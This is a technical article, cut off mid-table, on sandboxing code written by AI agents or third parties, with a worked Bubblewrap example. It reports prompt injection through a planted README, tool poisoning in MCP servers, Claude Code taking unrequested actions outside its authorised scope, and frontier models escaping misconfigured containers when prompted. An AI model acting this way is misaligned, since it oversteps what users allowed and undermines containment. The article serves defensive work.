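# Sandboxing code written by AI agents or third parties before it runs

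## What a sandbox does and why unread code needs one

A sandbox enforces limits on what a running program can read, write, execute or contact, however the program is written. Web browsers have long used sandboxes for code from strangers, and sandboxes are now also used for code from AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal step by step, using tools such as a command line. Agents now routinely write small programs and run them immediately, often before anyone has read them. Few users read the code of plugins they install from outside authors either.

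A connector is a small program that fetches data from an outside service and turns it into records for the host application, which is the program outside the sandbox that starts the connector and uses its results. For example, a connector might download invoices from an accounting service every night. It needs only one API key (a secret string that identifies the customer to the service), one network address and somewhere to put the invoices, but by default it gets access to much more.

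### A program runs with its user's permissions

When someone starts the invoice connector, the operating system creates a process, which is a running instance of a program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the disk and the network hardware. Other programs reach these only through system calls, which are requests to the kernel; the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Each process has numeric user IDs, which the kernel uses to determine what the process may access, according to the manual's *credentials(7)*. To read a private SSH key, the file that lets a developer log in to other machines, the connector makes one system call to open the file and another to read it. The kernel checks the process's IDs against the file's owner and permissions, finds that they match, and returns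 the contents.

The connector runs with the same IDs as the user's text editor, so that check gives the same result for both, and the connector can read the same keys and documents as the person who started it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes the same situation for coding agents, whose command-line tools run with the user's permissions on machines that often hold API tokens and valuable source code.

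Many people seem to run AI coding agents without a sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) reports a survey of 80 people. Of the 68 who used AI coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came from professional contacts, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech forums, and Prasakis treats the result as anecdotal.

### Three sources of harm

Code can do harm by mistake. A connector whose author meant well can still delete the wrong directory or write its key into a log. Evidence on how often this happens is indirect. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers. In one benchmark it covers, made up of 105 C and C++ tasks built around real historical vulnerabilities, the best pairing of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time. Those tasks are harder than writing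 a short invoice script, so the figure does not apply to such scripts, but it gives little reason to trust generated code merely because nobody intended harm. Another study in the survey counted unrequested actions across roughly 7,500 runs. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed an explicit statement of the authorised scope from the prompt.

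Malicious code works as its author intended. A connector can download invoices correctly and also copy keys, and tests of the invoice function will pass. Rashidi cites a study of 1,899 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents find and call outside tools. The researchers found tool poisoning, meaning malicious instructions inside a tool's description, in 5.5% of the servers and conventional vulnerabilities in 7.2%. The 5.5% figure is perhaps the closest to a count of malicious servers, though a suspicious description does not prove who put it there or why.

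An agent can also produce harmful code because of something it has read. Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that an AI agent treats as an instruction. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a connector to GitHub, the code-hosting site, that passes malware checks and then loads a README file with planted instructions into the model's context. The agent may then write the code that whoever planted the instructions wanted, even though the user and the connector's author are both honest.

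A sandbox works the same way in all these cases. Prasakis assumes an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox and says the reason for the hostility doesn't matter. Anthropic notes that if a key never enters the sandbox, no code inside can send it out, whether the cause is a user, a model or an attacker. The cause matters much more for other defences. Testing finds some mistakes, but a malicious author can write code to pass the tests, and an author's good reputation doesn't protect against a hostile web page that the agent has read.

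### How a sandbox sets its limits

A list of what the code can read, what it can write, and what it can reach over the network describes any sandbox better than the name of the technology does. A good sandbox for the invoice connector would let it read only its own program files and one API key, write only to one output directory, and connect only to the accounting service.

Linux can enforce much of this with namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own view of one resource, and the Linux manual's *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including ones for mounted files, process IDs and network devices. With a mount namespace, the host application can start the connector in a file tree that contains the Python interpreter and an output directory but no home directory. The process's IDs would still match those on the SSH key, but the key's path would not exist in that tree. The host application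 can also give the connector a network namespace that has no device connected to the outside. Bubblewrap, a small Linux program, sets up these namespaces from command-line options.

A seccomp filter is a set of rules that tells the Linux kernel which system calls a process may make. For example, it can block `ptrace`, which lets one process inspect and control another, by having the kernel return an error instead of executing the call. The filter can check only the call's number and raw arguments, and it cannot follow pointers. Because a file name reaches the kernel as a pointer to text in memory, a filter can block the opening of all files but cannot allow one path and block another. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

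Child processes inherit the filter, so the connector cannot escape it by starting a second program. This is a major reason to set limits in the operating system. NVIDIA notes that an agent application can inspect a command before it starts but cannot see or control the subprocess that follows.

The invoice connector does need some network access, which a sandbox usually provides through an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that all permitted outgoing traffic must pass through and that can refuse it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a Claude Code sandbox whose only route to the internet is a local socket leading to such a proxy, which restricts the domains a process can connect to. The proxy works from an allowlist, a list of permitted hosts, paths or commands, with everything else refused. The invoice connector's allowlist might have a single entry, the address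 of the accounting service. That entry typically comes from the connector's manifest, the file that lists its name, entry point, permissions and declared hosts (the network addresses its developer says it needs), so whoever wrote the unread code also proposes the allowlist.

A denylist, which permits everything except what it names, is weaker. Rashidi reports a test of 1,709 command denylists from GitHub in which 69.0% to 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. Those lists blocked commands rather than hosts, but any denylist has the same problem because its author has to think of everything it should block in advance.

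All of these parts can have bugs. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that keeps an agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines. Its trusted computing base includes the hardware, the platform firmware, and the supervising machine with its kernel, supervisor, policy engines, device backends and audit service. The design also relies on the user to choose the intended policy. For the invoice connector under Bubblewrap, the list would include the processor, the Linux kernel, Bubblewrap, the proxy and the host application that chose the settings. Some components deserve more confidence than others. Before launching code execution in its chat product, Anthropic focused its review on the newer components it had built itself, because the established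 isolation software around them had already faced well-resourced attackers for years.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Suppose the connector can write only to its output directory but can read the user's home directory and contact any server. It can then send the SSH key to any server its author chooses. The write limit doesn't prevent this because reading and sending the key doesn't require writing to disk.

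Even if the network limit is strict, a connector that can write to the home directory can change files that run automatically later, such as the shell's start-up file, which NVIDIA gives as an example. Anything the connector adds to that file runs outside the sandbox with the user's permissions and network access, so the proxy's rule doesn't restrict it. Anthropic considers the same two cases and also concludes that a sandbox needs limits on both network access and file writes to be effective. NVIDIA goes further and would block writes to an agent's configuration files even inside the working directory, because the commands in them often run outside the sandbox.

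Prasakis describes the two limits as two boundaries. One protects the host machine from the code. The other stops data from leaving the sandbox and stops the code from using the user's machine to attack outsiders. So even a program that has no secrets to read should not have open network access.

Connectors are hard to sandbox because they need both a secret and a network connection. Even with the best settings above, the invoice connector can send its key and the invoices to any account or function on its declared host. It can also return invoices with the wrong amounts, because file and network rules don't check whether records are accurate.

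### Three strengths of isolation

Sandboxes also differ in how much stands between the code and the host's kernel.

| Isolation | What handles the code's system calls | Trusted part | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox, such as Bubblewrap with a seccomp filter | The host's kernel, within limits | The host kernel and the sandbox's settings | Little delay, but someone must fit the limits to each program |
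| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A separate program that reimplements Linux | That program and its file helper, with the restricted host kernel behind them | Slower system calls and file access, extra memory, some incompatible programs |
| Virtual machine, such as Firecracker or Kata Containers | A full kernel of its own | The virtual machine monitor, the host support code beneath it and the hardware | Memory for each machine and the time to boot a kernel |

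The weakness of a process sandbox is its shared kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in small virtual machines, observes that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. The advantage of a process sandbox is that it starts quickly. *Sandlock* (2026), a process sandbox for agent code, sets a design goal of starting in under 10 milliseconds. It argues that heavier machinery is out of proportion to a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds.

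gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a kernel-like program called the Sentry in between. When sandboxed code makes a system call, the Sentry intercepts it and handles it in its own code. A request for a process ID, for instance, gets its answer from the Sentry's own table, and the host kernel never receives the call. Other requests do lead the Sentry to make calls of its own, from a restricted set. The gVisor developers argue that an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel to get out.

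How much a sandbox slows code depends on what the code does. A gVisor (2021) post on production use at Ant put the overhead of intercepting a system call at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call. Pure computation has no added overhead, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*. In a healthcare deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer and sequential file reads had 20 to 40% overhead. Neither mattered much because model calls took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. The overhead would probably matter as little for a connector that mostly waits for a remote server.

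A virtual machine gives the code its own kernel, and an attacker who controls that kernel still has to get past the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the machine. *Tracekit Box* reports boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds for Firecracker, a minimal monitor.

Sources disagree about whether this is always the safest choice. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor below full virtualisation because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system. The gVisor developers call virtual machines the gold standard, but gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer, since the code that emulates devices can also have exploitable bugs. The developers have an interest in defending gVisor, but their point seems right. The table's ranking is a reasonable default only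 for attacks on the kernel. If a virtual machine has the user's home directory mounted and an open network, code inside it can steal the SSH key as easily as code running without a sandbox.

### Approving an action and reviewing code

People can also intervene before unread code takes effect, through action approval or code review, which are easy to confuse. In action approval, a person allows or refuses each command, file edit or connection that an agent proposes as it works. In code review, a person reads the finished connector before it is installed, including the branches that have not run.

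Action approval does little to control the invoice connector, which runs at night with nobody watching. Even during development, an approval prompt may show a script's name but not its contents, and people who see many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic contrasts this kind of supervision with containment, which limits what the agent can do.

A reviewer can catch problems that no sandbox will, such as a connector that silently drops credit notes, but the review covers only the text that the reviewer read. Anthropic points out that a user can inspect a locally installed tool and pin its version, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after approval. Rashidi finds the same weakness in a study of agent plugins, where a single approval lasts indefinitely. The invoice connector falls between the two, with fixed code on the user's disk and a remote service that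 its operator can alter. A review of it therefore covers one version and one set of declared hosts, and a change to either requires another review.

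## A generated connector under Bubblewrap, step by step

A constructed example shows how these limits work together. A small company wants its electricity readings in its own database and asks an AI agent to write a connector. The supplier publishes the readings at one address, `readings.example`, and requires an API key with each request. Every night the connector should download the previous day's 48 half-hourly readings and turn each into a record with a meter number, a start time and an amount of energy. The agent writes about a hundred lines of Python and a manifest with `readings.example` as the only declared host. The host application, running on Linux, first starts the connector under Bubblewrap before anyone has read either file.

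### Where Bubblewrap came from

Bubblewrap began as a small helper program in xdg-app, the Linux desktop packaging system later renamed Flatpak. The helper set up the sandbox for each application. According to GNOME's *Using bubblewrap in xdg-app*, the developers saw other uses for it, such as isolating software builds from the machine they run on, but its code was too closely tied to xdg-app, so they turned it into a smaller, more general tool. GNOME's *flatpak a history* (2018) dates the split to Flatpak 0.6, released in May 2016. By early June, McVittie (2016) had reported Bubblewrap's first release, version 0.1.0.

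In 2016, ordinary users on some Linux systems had no safe way to create a container. User namespaces provide one by giving an ordinary user an administrator's powers over only a private set of namespaces. But Walters (2016), in *Introducing bubblewrap*, noted that CentOS 7 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 had disabled user namespaces for unprivileged users, even though desktop programs and build systems needed containers that those users could create. Docker and similar tools were no substitute because, according to Bubblewrap's README, a user with access to them can trivially become root, the administrator account, on the whole machine.

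Bubblewrap's developers therefore supported installing it setuid root. A setuid-root program starts with root's privileges no matter who runs it. Bubblewrap used those privileges for a few setup steps and gave them up before it started the sandboxed program.

Ten years later, in April 2026, McVittie (2026) reported in *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163* that a local user could misuse the root privileges of a setuid copy of version 0.11.0 or 0.11.1. Most distributions were safe because they no longer installed bubblewrap setuid; Debian had stopped with version 11 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux with version 8. Bubblewrap 0.11.2 fixed the flaw and by default refuses to run setuid. In August, bubblewrap's *Release 0.12.0* removed setuid support.

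Current versions of Bubblewrap have only the privileges of the user who starts them, and they depend on user namespaces. An administrator can disable user namespaces by setting the permitted number to zero, and Debian's package notes warn that Bubblewrap will not work with that setting. In that case, the host application in the example should refuse to run the connector.

### A tool for building sandboxes

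The maintainers write in the README that Bubblewrap is "not a complete, ready-made sandbox with a specific security policy". Some programs use it to contain hostile code, while others, such as the games platform Steam, use it only to rearrange the file tree that a program sees. Its protection therefore depends entirely on the options that the calling program passes to it.

The maintainers also assign blame on this basis. In 2017, a Flatpak application could escape its sandbox by sending input to the terminal that launched it. Bubblewrap's security policy classes this as a vulnerability in Flatpak, because Flatpak chose the options. By the same reasoning, if the electricity connector reads an SSH key because the host application exposed the home directory, the fault is in the host application.

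Bubblewrap's protection depends heavily on the options used. One of the first published examples, in GNOME's post, runs a program with the whole disk visible but read-only, and the program's attempt to create a file fails with the message "Read-only file system". This helps protect against accidental damage, but it would be a poor sandbox for a connector, which could still read every key and document that its user can read.

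### The command, option by option

The host application could start the connector with the following command. The paths are invented for this example, and the options follow Debian's current manual page for `bwrap`, the Bubblewrap command.

```
bwrap \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib \
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --ro-bind /srv/connectors/meter /app \
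  --bind /srv/runs/meter-today /out \
  --size 67108864 --tmpfs /tmp \
  --proc /proc \
  --dev /dev \
  --remount-ro / \
  --clearenv \
  --setenv PATH /usr/bin \
  --chdir /out \
  --unshare-all \
  --unshare-user \
  --disable-userns \
  --new-session \
  --die-with-parent \
  --seccomp 9 \
  /usr/bin/python3 /app/connector.py 9< /srv/policy/connector.bpf
```

**Files.** Bubblewrap starts from an empty root. It creates a new mount namespace whose top directory is a tmpfs, a temporary file system in memory that the kernel discards when the last process in the sandbox exits. Everything else in the connector's file system comes from options, and Bubblewrap applies the file options in the order they appear.

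The first `--ro-bind` creates a bind mount, which makes a chosen file or directory appear at a chosen place. Here, the machine's `/usr` directory, which contains the Python interpreter and the system libraries, appears read-only at the same place in the sandbox. The three `--symlink` options recreate the short paths, such as `/lib`, that programs use to reach parts of `/usr`. The connector can therefore see which software the machine has, which is usually harmless. But it can also read a password that an administrator left in a script under `/usr/local`, if the script's permissions allow it.

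A second read-only bind puts the connector's own code at `/app`. The connector needs to read this code but not change it. If it could change the code, later runs might execute something no person had reviewed.

The `--bind` option makes `/out` a writable directory on the machine's disk, the only one that survives the run. The host application should create a new directory for each run so that one run cannot leave files for the next. `--tmpfs` provides a private `/tmp` in memory, limited here to 64 MiB. Order matters here too, because `--size` affects only the next tmpfs.

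`--proc` and `--dev` create new `/proc` and `/dev` directories, which many programs need. The new `/proc` describes running processes, and with a process-ID namespace it lists only those in the sandbox. The new `/dev` contains basic devices, such as the source of random numbers, but not the machine's disks. Ordinary binds don't allow device access either; that requires `--dev-bind`.

Without `--remount-ro /`, the connector could still create files in the temporary root. A connector that wrote its results there by mistake would appear to succeed, but the files would vanish when the sandbox exited. The option makes such writes fail immediately. It affects only the root mount, so `/out` and `/tmp` stay writable.

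**Environment variables.** A program normally inherits the environment of the program that started it, and host applications often keep database passwords and API keys there. `--clearenv` removes every variable except `PWD` (the current directory), and `--setenv` then adds back what the connector needs. In the opposite order, `--clearenv` would also delete the value set by `--setenv`.

The host application also has to make sure that the connector inherits only the open files and sockets meant for it. A new file tree does not close files or sockets that are already open, and no option in the command does so either.

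**Namespaces.** `--unshare-all` requests every kind of namespace Bubblewrap can create. The process-ID namespace hides other programs, and the IPC namespace gives the connector its own shared memory and semaphores, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. The sandbox also gets its own hostname and its own view of control groups, which the kernel uses to measure and limit the resources used by groups of processes.

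The network namespace has the largest effect. According to the README, it contains only a loopback device, the interface a machine uses to connect to itself. The connector therefore cannot reach the internet or other computers in the office. It also cannot reach a database listening on the machine's loopback address, because the sandbox has a separate loopback.

The `--disable-userns` option stops the connector from creating more user namespaces, where it could rearrange its file tree. It also blocks its access to kernel code that ordinary processes can reach only through such a namespace. That code has had serious bugs, and the README cites a 2016 vulnerability that let a local user become root through user namespaces.

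According to the manual, this option requires `--unshare-user`. `--unshare-all` includes only the weaker `--unshare-user-try`, which skips the user namespace if the kernel can't create one. The command above therefore includes both `--unshare-all` and `--unshare-user`, although the second looks redundant.

**Terminal and lifetime.** `--new-session` disconnects the sandbox from the terminal, which removes the cause of the 2017 Flatpak flaw. An Open Build Service package changelog shows that Bubblewrap 0.1.6 fixed the problem and 0.1.7 made the disconnection optional. Callers who want the protection now have to pass the flag or block the relevant terminal operation with a seccomp filter.

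`--die-with-parent` kills every process in the sandbox if Bubblewrap or the program that started it dies. Without it, the connector could keep running after the host application crashes, with nothing to collect its results or stop it.

**System calls.** `--seccomp 9` loads a compiled seccomp filter from file descriptor 9, a numbered handle to an open file. The last part of the command opens the filter on that descriptor. Bubblewrap installs the filter at the end of its own set-up, so the filter can block the mount operations that Bubblewrap has just used. According to the same changelog, the filter must allow at least `execve`, `waitpid` and `write`, which start a program, wait for one to finish and write data.

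The filter should be an allowlist. Flatpak used a denylist that omitted some newer mount-related calls. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-41133* (2021) describes how an application could use those calls to make services outside its sandbox treat it as an ordinary program. Flatpak 1.12.0 fixed this. The drawback of an allowlist is that a Python update may start using a call that isn't on the list, and a harmless connector will then stop working until someone adds the call.

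A repeated `--seccomp` option replaces the earlier filter, which could silently discard part of a policy. Callers who want several filters have to use `--add-seccomp-fd` for each one.

Bubblewrap applies two more restrictions by default. It leaves the sandboxed process with no capabilities, which are the separate powers that make up root's authority in Linux. It also sets a kernel flag that stops programs from gaining privileges when they start. So although the connector can find `sudo` in `/usr/bin`, it can't use it to become root.

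If part of the set-up fails, Bubblewrap normally exits with an error and never starts the program. Version 0.12.0 added `--not-a-security-boundary`, which turns some of those errors into warnings for callers such as Steam. A host application should never use this option for code that no one has read.

### What the connector sees

The connector makes ordinary system calls, and the kernel returns ordinary results, some of which are errors. The connector receives no notice that it is in a sandbox.

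| The connector tries to | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file in the user's home directory | "No such file or directory" | No option put the home directory in the sandbox |
| Change its own code in `/app` | "Read-only file system" | `--ro-bind` |
| Create a file in `/` | "Read-only file system" | `--remount-ro /` |
| Write to `/tmp` | Succeeds, but the file disappears after the run | `--tmpfs` |
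| Write records to `/out` | Succeeds, and the file stays on the machine's disk | `--bind` |
| List running processes | Only the processes in the sandbox | `--unshare-all` with `--proc` |
| Connect to an outside address | "Network is unreachable" | `--unshare-all` |
| Connect to a database on the machine's loopback address | "Connection refused" | The sandbox has its own loopback |

### Limits on processor time and memory

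Bubblewrap does not itself cap processor time or memory, so a connector with an endless loop would occupy a processor core all night without exceeding any of these limits. The `--size` option limits a single temporary file system, and the control-group namespace only changes the connector's view of the control groups.

The host application has to set such caps by other means. For example, it can call `setrlimit` to set resource limits that its child processes inherit. glycin, the library that GNOME programs use to decode images, runs its decoders under Bubblewrap and limits their memory this way before starting them. Inside Flatpak, where it cannot call Bubblewrap directly, it wraps the decoder in the `prlimit` command. Another image decoder, glycin-ng, can limit both memory and processor time, but both limits are off by default.

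These resource limits apply to each process separately. If the connector is limited to 256 MB and starts ten copies of itself, the copies can use 2,560 MB together. A control group instead caps the total for all the processes in it. Its memory cap also counts files in `/tmp`, which take up memory without belonging to any process.

A limit on processor time doesn't stop a connector that waits forever for a slow server, since waiting uses almost none. The host application needs an ordinary timer for that. When the timer runs out, the application kills Bubblewrap, and `--die-with-parent` ensures that the connector is killed too.

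### First design: the connector makes its own requests

With the command so far, the connector can't download anything. In the first design, the host application adds one route out through an egress proxy that allows connections only to declared hosts.

The proxy listens on a Unix socket, a special file through which programs on the same machine exchange data. A network namespace does not cut off a Unix socket that has a path in the file tree. The host application can therefore bind that one file into the sandbox, and the connector can reach the proxy but nothing else on the network. The design needs three more options, which have to come before `--remount-ro /` because Bubblewrap must still be able to create their destinations:

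```
  --ro-bind /run/egress/meter.sock /run/proxy.sock \
  --ro-bind /etc/ssl/certs /etc/ssl/certs \
  --ro-bind-data 8 /run/api-key \
```

The second line provides the certificates the connector uses to check that it is connected to the real `readings.example`. The third copies the API key from an open file descriptor into a read-only file. Passing the key with `--setenv` would be simpler, but would put it on Bubblewrap's command line, which other users of the machine can often see in the process list.

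When the connector asks for `readings.example`, the proxy finds the name on its allowlist, opens the connection and passes encrypted data in both directions.

The proxy limits the connector only if the sandbox has no other route to the network. Keeping the machine's network with `--share-net` and setting an environment variable that points programs to the proxy might seem easier, but the connector could then connect to any server directly. Most networking libraries follow that variable, but nothing forces the connector to use them.

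The weakness of this design is that code that nobody has read holds the key and composes the requests. An ordinary proxy can record which host the connector contacts and how much data passes, but it cannot read the encrypted contents. If the supplier's service also lets customers change their contract, the connector could use the same key to change it.

### Second design: the host application fetches and the connector only parses

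In the second design, the host application downloads the readings and passes the raw bytes to the connector through standard input, the channel from which a program reads piped data. The connector only parses those bytes into structured data, so it runs without network access.

The sandbox then needs neither the proxy socket nor the certificates, and the key stays outside. The parser can return its records through standard output, so the host application can also drop the writable `/out` directory and start the parser in `/tmp`. The seccomp filter can block socket creation as a second layer of network restriction. The agent still describes the request, but in the manifest, as an address with a placeholder for the date. A person can check that line in a few seconds, whereas networking code is harder to check because it can build an address in many ways.

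glycin uses this design for images. It starts one sandboxed process per image file and streams the file's contents to it through a Unix socket, so the decoder can handle an image from the internet without any network access of its own. The process gets read access to the necessary parts of the file system, none of the caller's environment variables and a seccomp allowlist. It returns the decoded picture in a block of shared memory, which glycin seals before passing it on.

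GNOME's developers had good reason to isolate this kind of code. GNOME describes libraries that parse file formats as notorious for memory-safety bugs and cites a 2023 flaw in the WebP image format that could let an image run code on the viewer's machine. Several of glycin's decoders, including those for HEIC and JPEG XL, still use C++, a language in which such bugs are common. A Python parser for electricity readings has much less of this risk, but the sandbox is still useful because an agent wrote the parser and nobody has read it.

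In the second design, the parser never receives the API key and so cannot misuse it. It also has no network connection, so it cannot send the readings to anyone or download more code after it starts. If the supplier's server returns data that exploits a bug in the parser, the attacker gains control of a process that holds one day's readings. In the first design, which uses the proxy, the attacker would also get the key and a working route to the declared host.

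A malicious parser could still leak data by hiding it in a record field that the host application later publishes or sends elsewhere. It has little to leak, though, because it can read only the system libraries, its own code and the bytes it was given.

The design fits best when someone can describe every request in advance, as with one download per day. But many services return long results in pages, and each page contains a token that the client must send to get the next one. The host application could extract the token by a fixed rule, but then it parses part of the response outside the sandbox. Or the parser could return the token, but then code that no one has read chooses part of the next request and could put other data there. Strict limits on the token's length and format reduce how much other data the code can send this way, but don't eliminate it.

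glycin had to make a similar exception. Some SVG drawings include other image files, so for that format glycin mounts the drawing's directory into the sandbox. The decoder can then read whatever else is in that directory.

The second design is clearly better for the electricity connector. The proxy is better for services with complicated logins or long chains of dependent requests, where the host application would otherwise have to reproduce most of the connector's logic.

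### What remains trusted

The seccomp filter and `--disable-userns` reduce how much of the shared kernel the connector can reach, but a bug in the remaining part could let it escape the sandbox. Debian's package description recommends Bubblewrap for "semi-trusted applications", such as thumbnail generators and parts of web browsers. A connector from the company's own agent arguably belongs in that group, but one from an unknown author probably doesn't, so a virtual machine would be the more cautious choice for it.

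Bubblewrap's set-up code also has to be correct. In August 2026, *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox* (McVittie, 2026) disclosed a flaw in every version before 0.12.0. During set-up, before any sandboxed code ran, files that Bubblewrap created on top of attacker-controlled content, such as a malicious application image, could end up outside the sandbox. These files had only the permissions of the user who started Bubblewrap. Version 0.12.0 has the kernel confine each path to the sandbox's root while Bubblewrap creates the file. The command above creates nothing inside `/app` or `/out`, the two directories whose contents come from the agent or its code, so it appears to avoid the flaw even on an older version.

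The fix reached some users later than others. Debian's *bubblewrap*, the package's tracking page, shows that the new version entered the stable release's security updates on the day of the disclosure. In October 2026 the page still listed packages from 2024 and 2025 for the two previous releases. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-87766 bubblewrap* (2026) lists its first fixes on 19 October, more than seven weeks after the disclosure. A host application that relies on Bubblewrap should therefore check which package is installed.

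**The bind list.** One unwise entry can undo the protection the other options provide, even if every option is valid. According to the README, anything mounted into the sandbox could help code gain privileges. Its example is the socket for D-Bus, the system Linux desktop programs use to request services from each other. A sandboxed program with full access to that socket can have commands run outside the sandbox, so the maintainers recommend putting a filtering proxy in front of it.

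*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a 2026 benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that frontier models prompted to escape often got out of containers with common misconfigurations. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the surveyed papers on agent security assumes an honest policy author, and that none deals with mistakes in writing the policy. The agent should therefore not be able to edit the electricity connector's bind list. If the connector fails with "No such file or directory", the agent may well propose adding the missing directory, and a person should decide whether the connector needs it.

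**The host application's fetching code.** The second design moves the download out of the sandbox, so the code that handles it now runs with the user's full permissions while communicating with the supplier's server. It has to check certificates, decompress the response and stop if the response is too large. It must also check the host against the manifest again after every redirect, since otherwise the server could send it to a host that nobody declared. It is better to trust this code than the connector because a person can review it once and use it for every connector, and established libraries handle most of these tasks. The first design requires the same trust in its proxy.

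Both designs send the API key to the declared host, `readings.example`, and the sandbox cannot verify that this address belongs to the supplier. If the agent copied a similar-looking address from a malicious web page, the second design would be no safer than the first, because the host application would send the key to the wrong server. Someone has to check the declared host against the supplier's own documentation before attaching a key. Even the correct server can return false readings if an attacker takes it over.

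**The accuracy of the parser's output.** The host application can check that it has received 48 records and that each has a meter number, a valid time and a positive amount. It also has to treat the output as untrusted data, including any file or link in `/out`. These checks don't prove that the amounts match the ones the supplier sent. A parser that labels watt-hours as kilowatt-hours makes every reading a thousand times too large, and its records could still pass.

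## Running code with the network removed: CodeAlchemy, MuninAI and Sandlock

In the second design for the electricity connector, code that nobody has read runs without network access, and the host application does the download. Three research systems from 2026 separate code from network access in a similar way. CodeAlchemy runs millions of code files to produce training data, MuninAI runs scripts written by a research assistant, and Sandlock confines the commands of coding agents. They differ mainly in how they handle work that needs a connection.

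### CodeAlchemy: install first, then disconnect

Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) wanted to train language models on what programs do when they run, as well as on their text. For *CodeAlchemy*, they had a model rewrite about 4 million source files in 14 languages so that each program would print a record of its steps, such as the value of a variable or the branch it took. A model also wrote the test scripts, and there was too much code for any team to read before running it.

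Many of these programs need libraries and would fail at their first import if the sandbox had no network from the start. The CodeAlchemy sandbox, which uses Bubblewrap, therefore works in two stages.

In the setup stage, the sandbox can reach package registries, the public servers that host code libraries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. All traffic passes through an egress proxy, which looks up the addresses of allowlisted registries in advance and refuses every other domain. The package manager keeps its downloads in temporary in-memory directories inside the sandbox.

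The sandbox then ends every process from the setup stage and creates a new network namespace with no connection. The program and its tests run there, with the installed libraries still available in memory.

Ending the old processes matters as much as creating the new namespace. A process normally stays in the network namespace where it started, and its open connections keep working. If an installation script left a helper running in the background, the main program could still reach the network through it. The sandbox prevents this by killing every process from the setup stage.

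Each sandbox is limited to 30 processes, 1,000 open files and 30 seconds of processor time. Gupta and colleagues used `prlimit` to limit memory to 30 GB per process, so the 30 processes in a sandbox could in principle request 900 GB in total. They ran 288 sandboxes in parallel on 12 machines.

They ran every file three times with the same random seeds and discarded files whose records were empty or differed between runs. They report losing about 75% of the files, but the 1.3 million that remained are about a third of the original 4 million. The filter protects the quality of the training data but does not improve security, because a program that misbehaves the same way every time will pass.

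### What the setup stage can read

Installing a package often runs code from that package. An npm package can include scripts that run during installation, and when pip builds a Python package from source, it runs the package's build code. So third-party code that nobody on the team has read can run while the sandbox still has a network connection.

That code has read-only access to the host's file system, with some directories hidden. The sandbox mounts temporary file systems over `/tmp`, `/var`, `/home`, `/usr/local` and `/opt`, and it blocks `/root`. This should hide users' home directories and most SSH keys. It also hides `/usr/local`, where the electricity connector could have found an administrator's password. But `/etc`, which contains the machine's configuration and account names, stays visible, as does any data disk mounted elsewhere. The code can read any files there that the account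 that started the sandbox can read. On a research cluster, that could include shared datasets.

Gupta and colleagues write that information can leave the sandbox only through standard output and standard error, the two text streams they capture. That fairly describes the second stage, but the claim is too strong for the whole system because the sandbox can also send data to the registries during the setup stage, which they do not discuss. Public registries accept uploads as well as downloads, and a proxy that filters by host name cannot block uploads while allowing downloads if a registry uses one host for both. The practical risk was probably modest, because the team kept only popular libraries and the machines may have held nothing sensitive outside the hidden directories.

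Hiding chosen directories is a denylist, so starting from an empty root, as the electricity connector's command does, would be safer. The setup stage could also block installation code. Pip can accept only pre-built packages, and npm can skip installation scripts, though some packages need that code to work.

### MuninAI: a fixed image and no installation

*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, an open-source assistant that a research group runs on its own hardware to search its collection of papers. Munin also writes code, for example to plot values it has found. It runs Python in a sandbox made from one fixed image, a file tree prepared in advance with the interpreter and scientific libraries. The script has no network access, cannot install packages, and can write to a single scratch directory. The sandbox caps its memory, number of processes and running time. An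 operator can also limit the sandbox to one or two processor cores when the cluster is busy.

Someone still had to download the libraries to build the image, but could choose and check them once, before any generated code existed. A malicious library in the image would also have no network connection when a script loaded it. The drawback is that scripts can't use libraries missing from the image.

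Munin's sandbox is active from the first import, not only when the tests begin. Importing a Python module already runs code, as this small file shows:

```python
# readings.py
import os

files = os.listdir("/")

def parse(data):
    return data.split(",")
```

A program may import `readings` only to use its `parse` function. To create that function, Python executes the file from top to bottom, so it also lists the root directory, even if the program never calls `parse`. A line that deletes files would also run during the import.

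A host application can easily run a connector with the user's permissions by mistake. Importing the connector outside the sandbox runs it, even if the import is only meant to check that the right functions exist. The host can instead take the entry point from the manifest, or use Python's `ast` module to analyse the source text without executing it.

### What Munin's labels certify

Munin labels each piece of generated code with the check it has passed. The programming language, not the model, determines the check. Fischer and colleagues considered letting the model decide whether a task needed the sandbox, but rejected this because its choice would vary between runs and it would have an incentive to pick the least demanding option.

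| Label | Language | What Munin does | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | Python | Runs the script in the sandbox | Wrong results, and errors in branches that the run did not reach |
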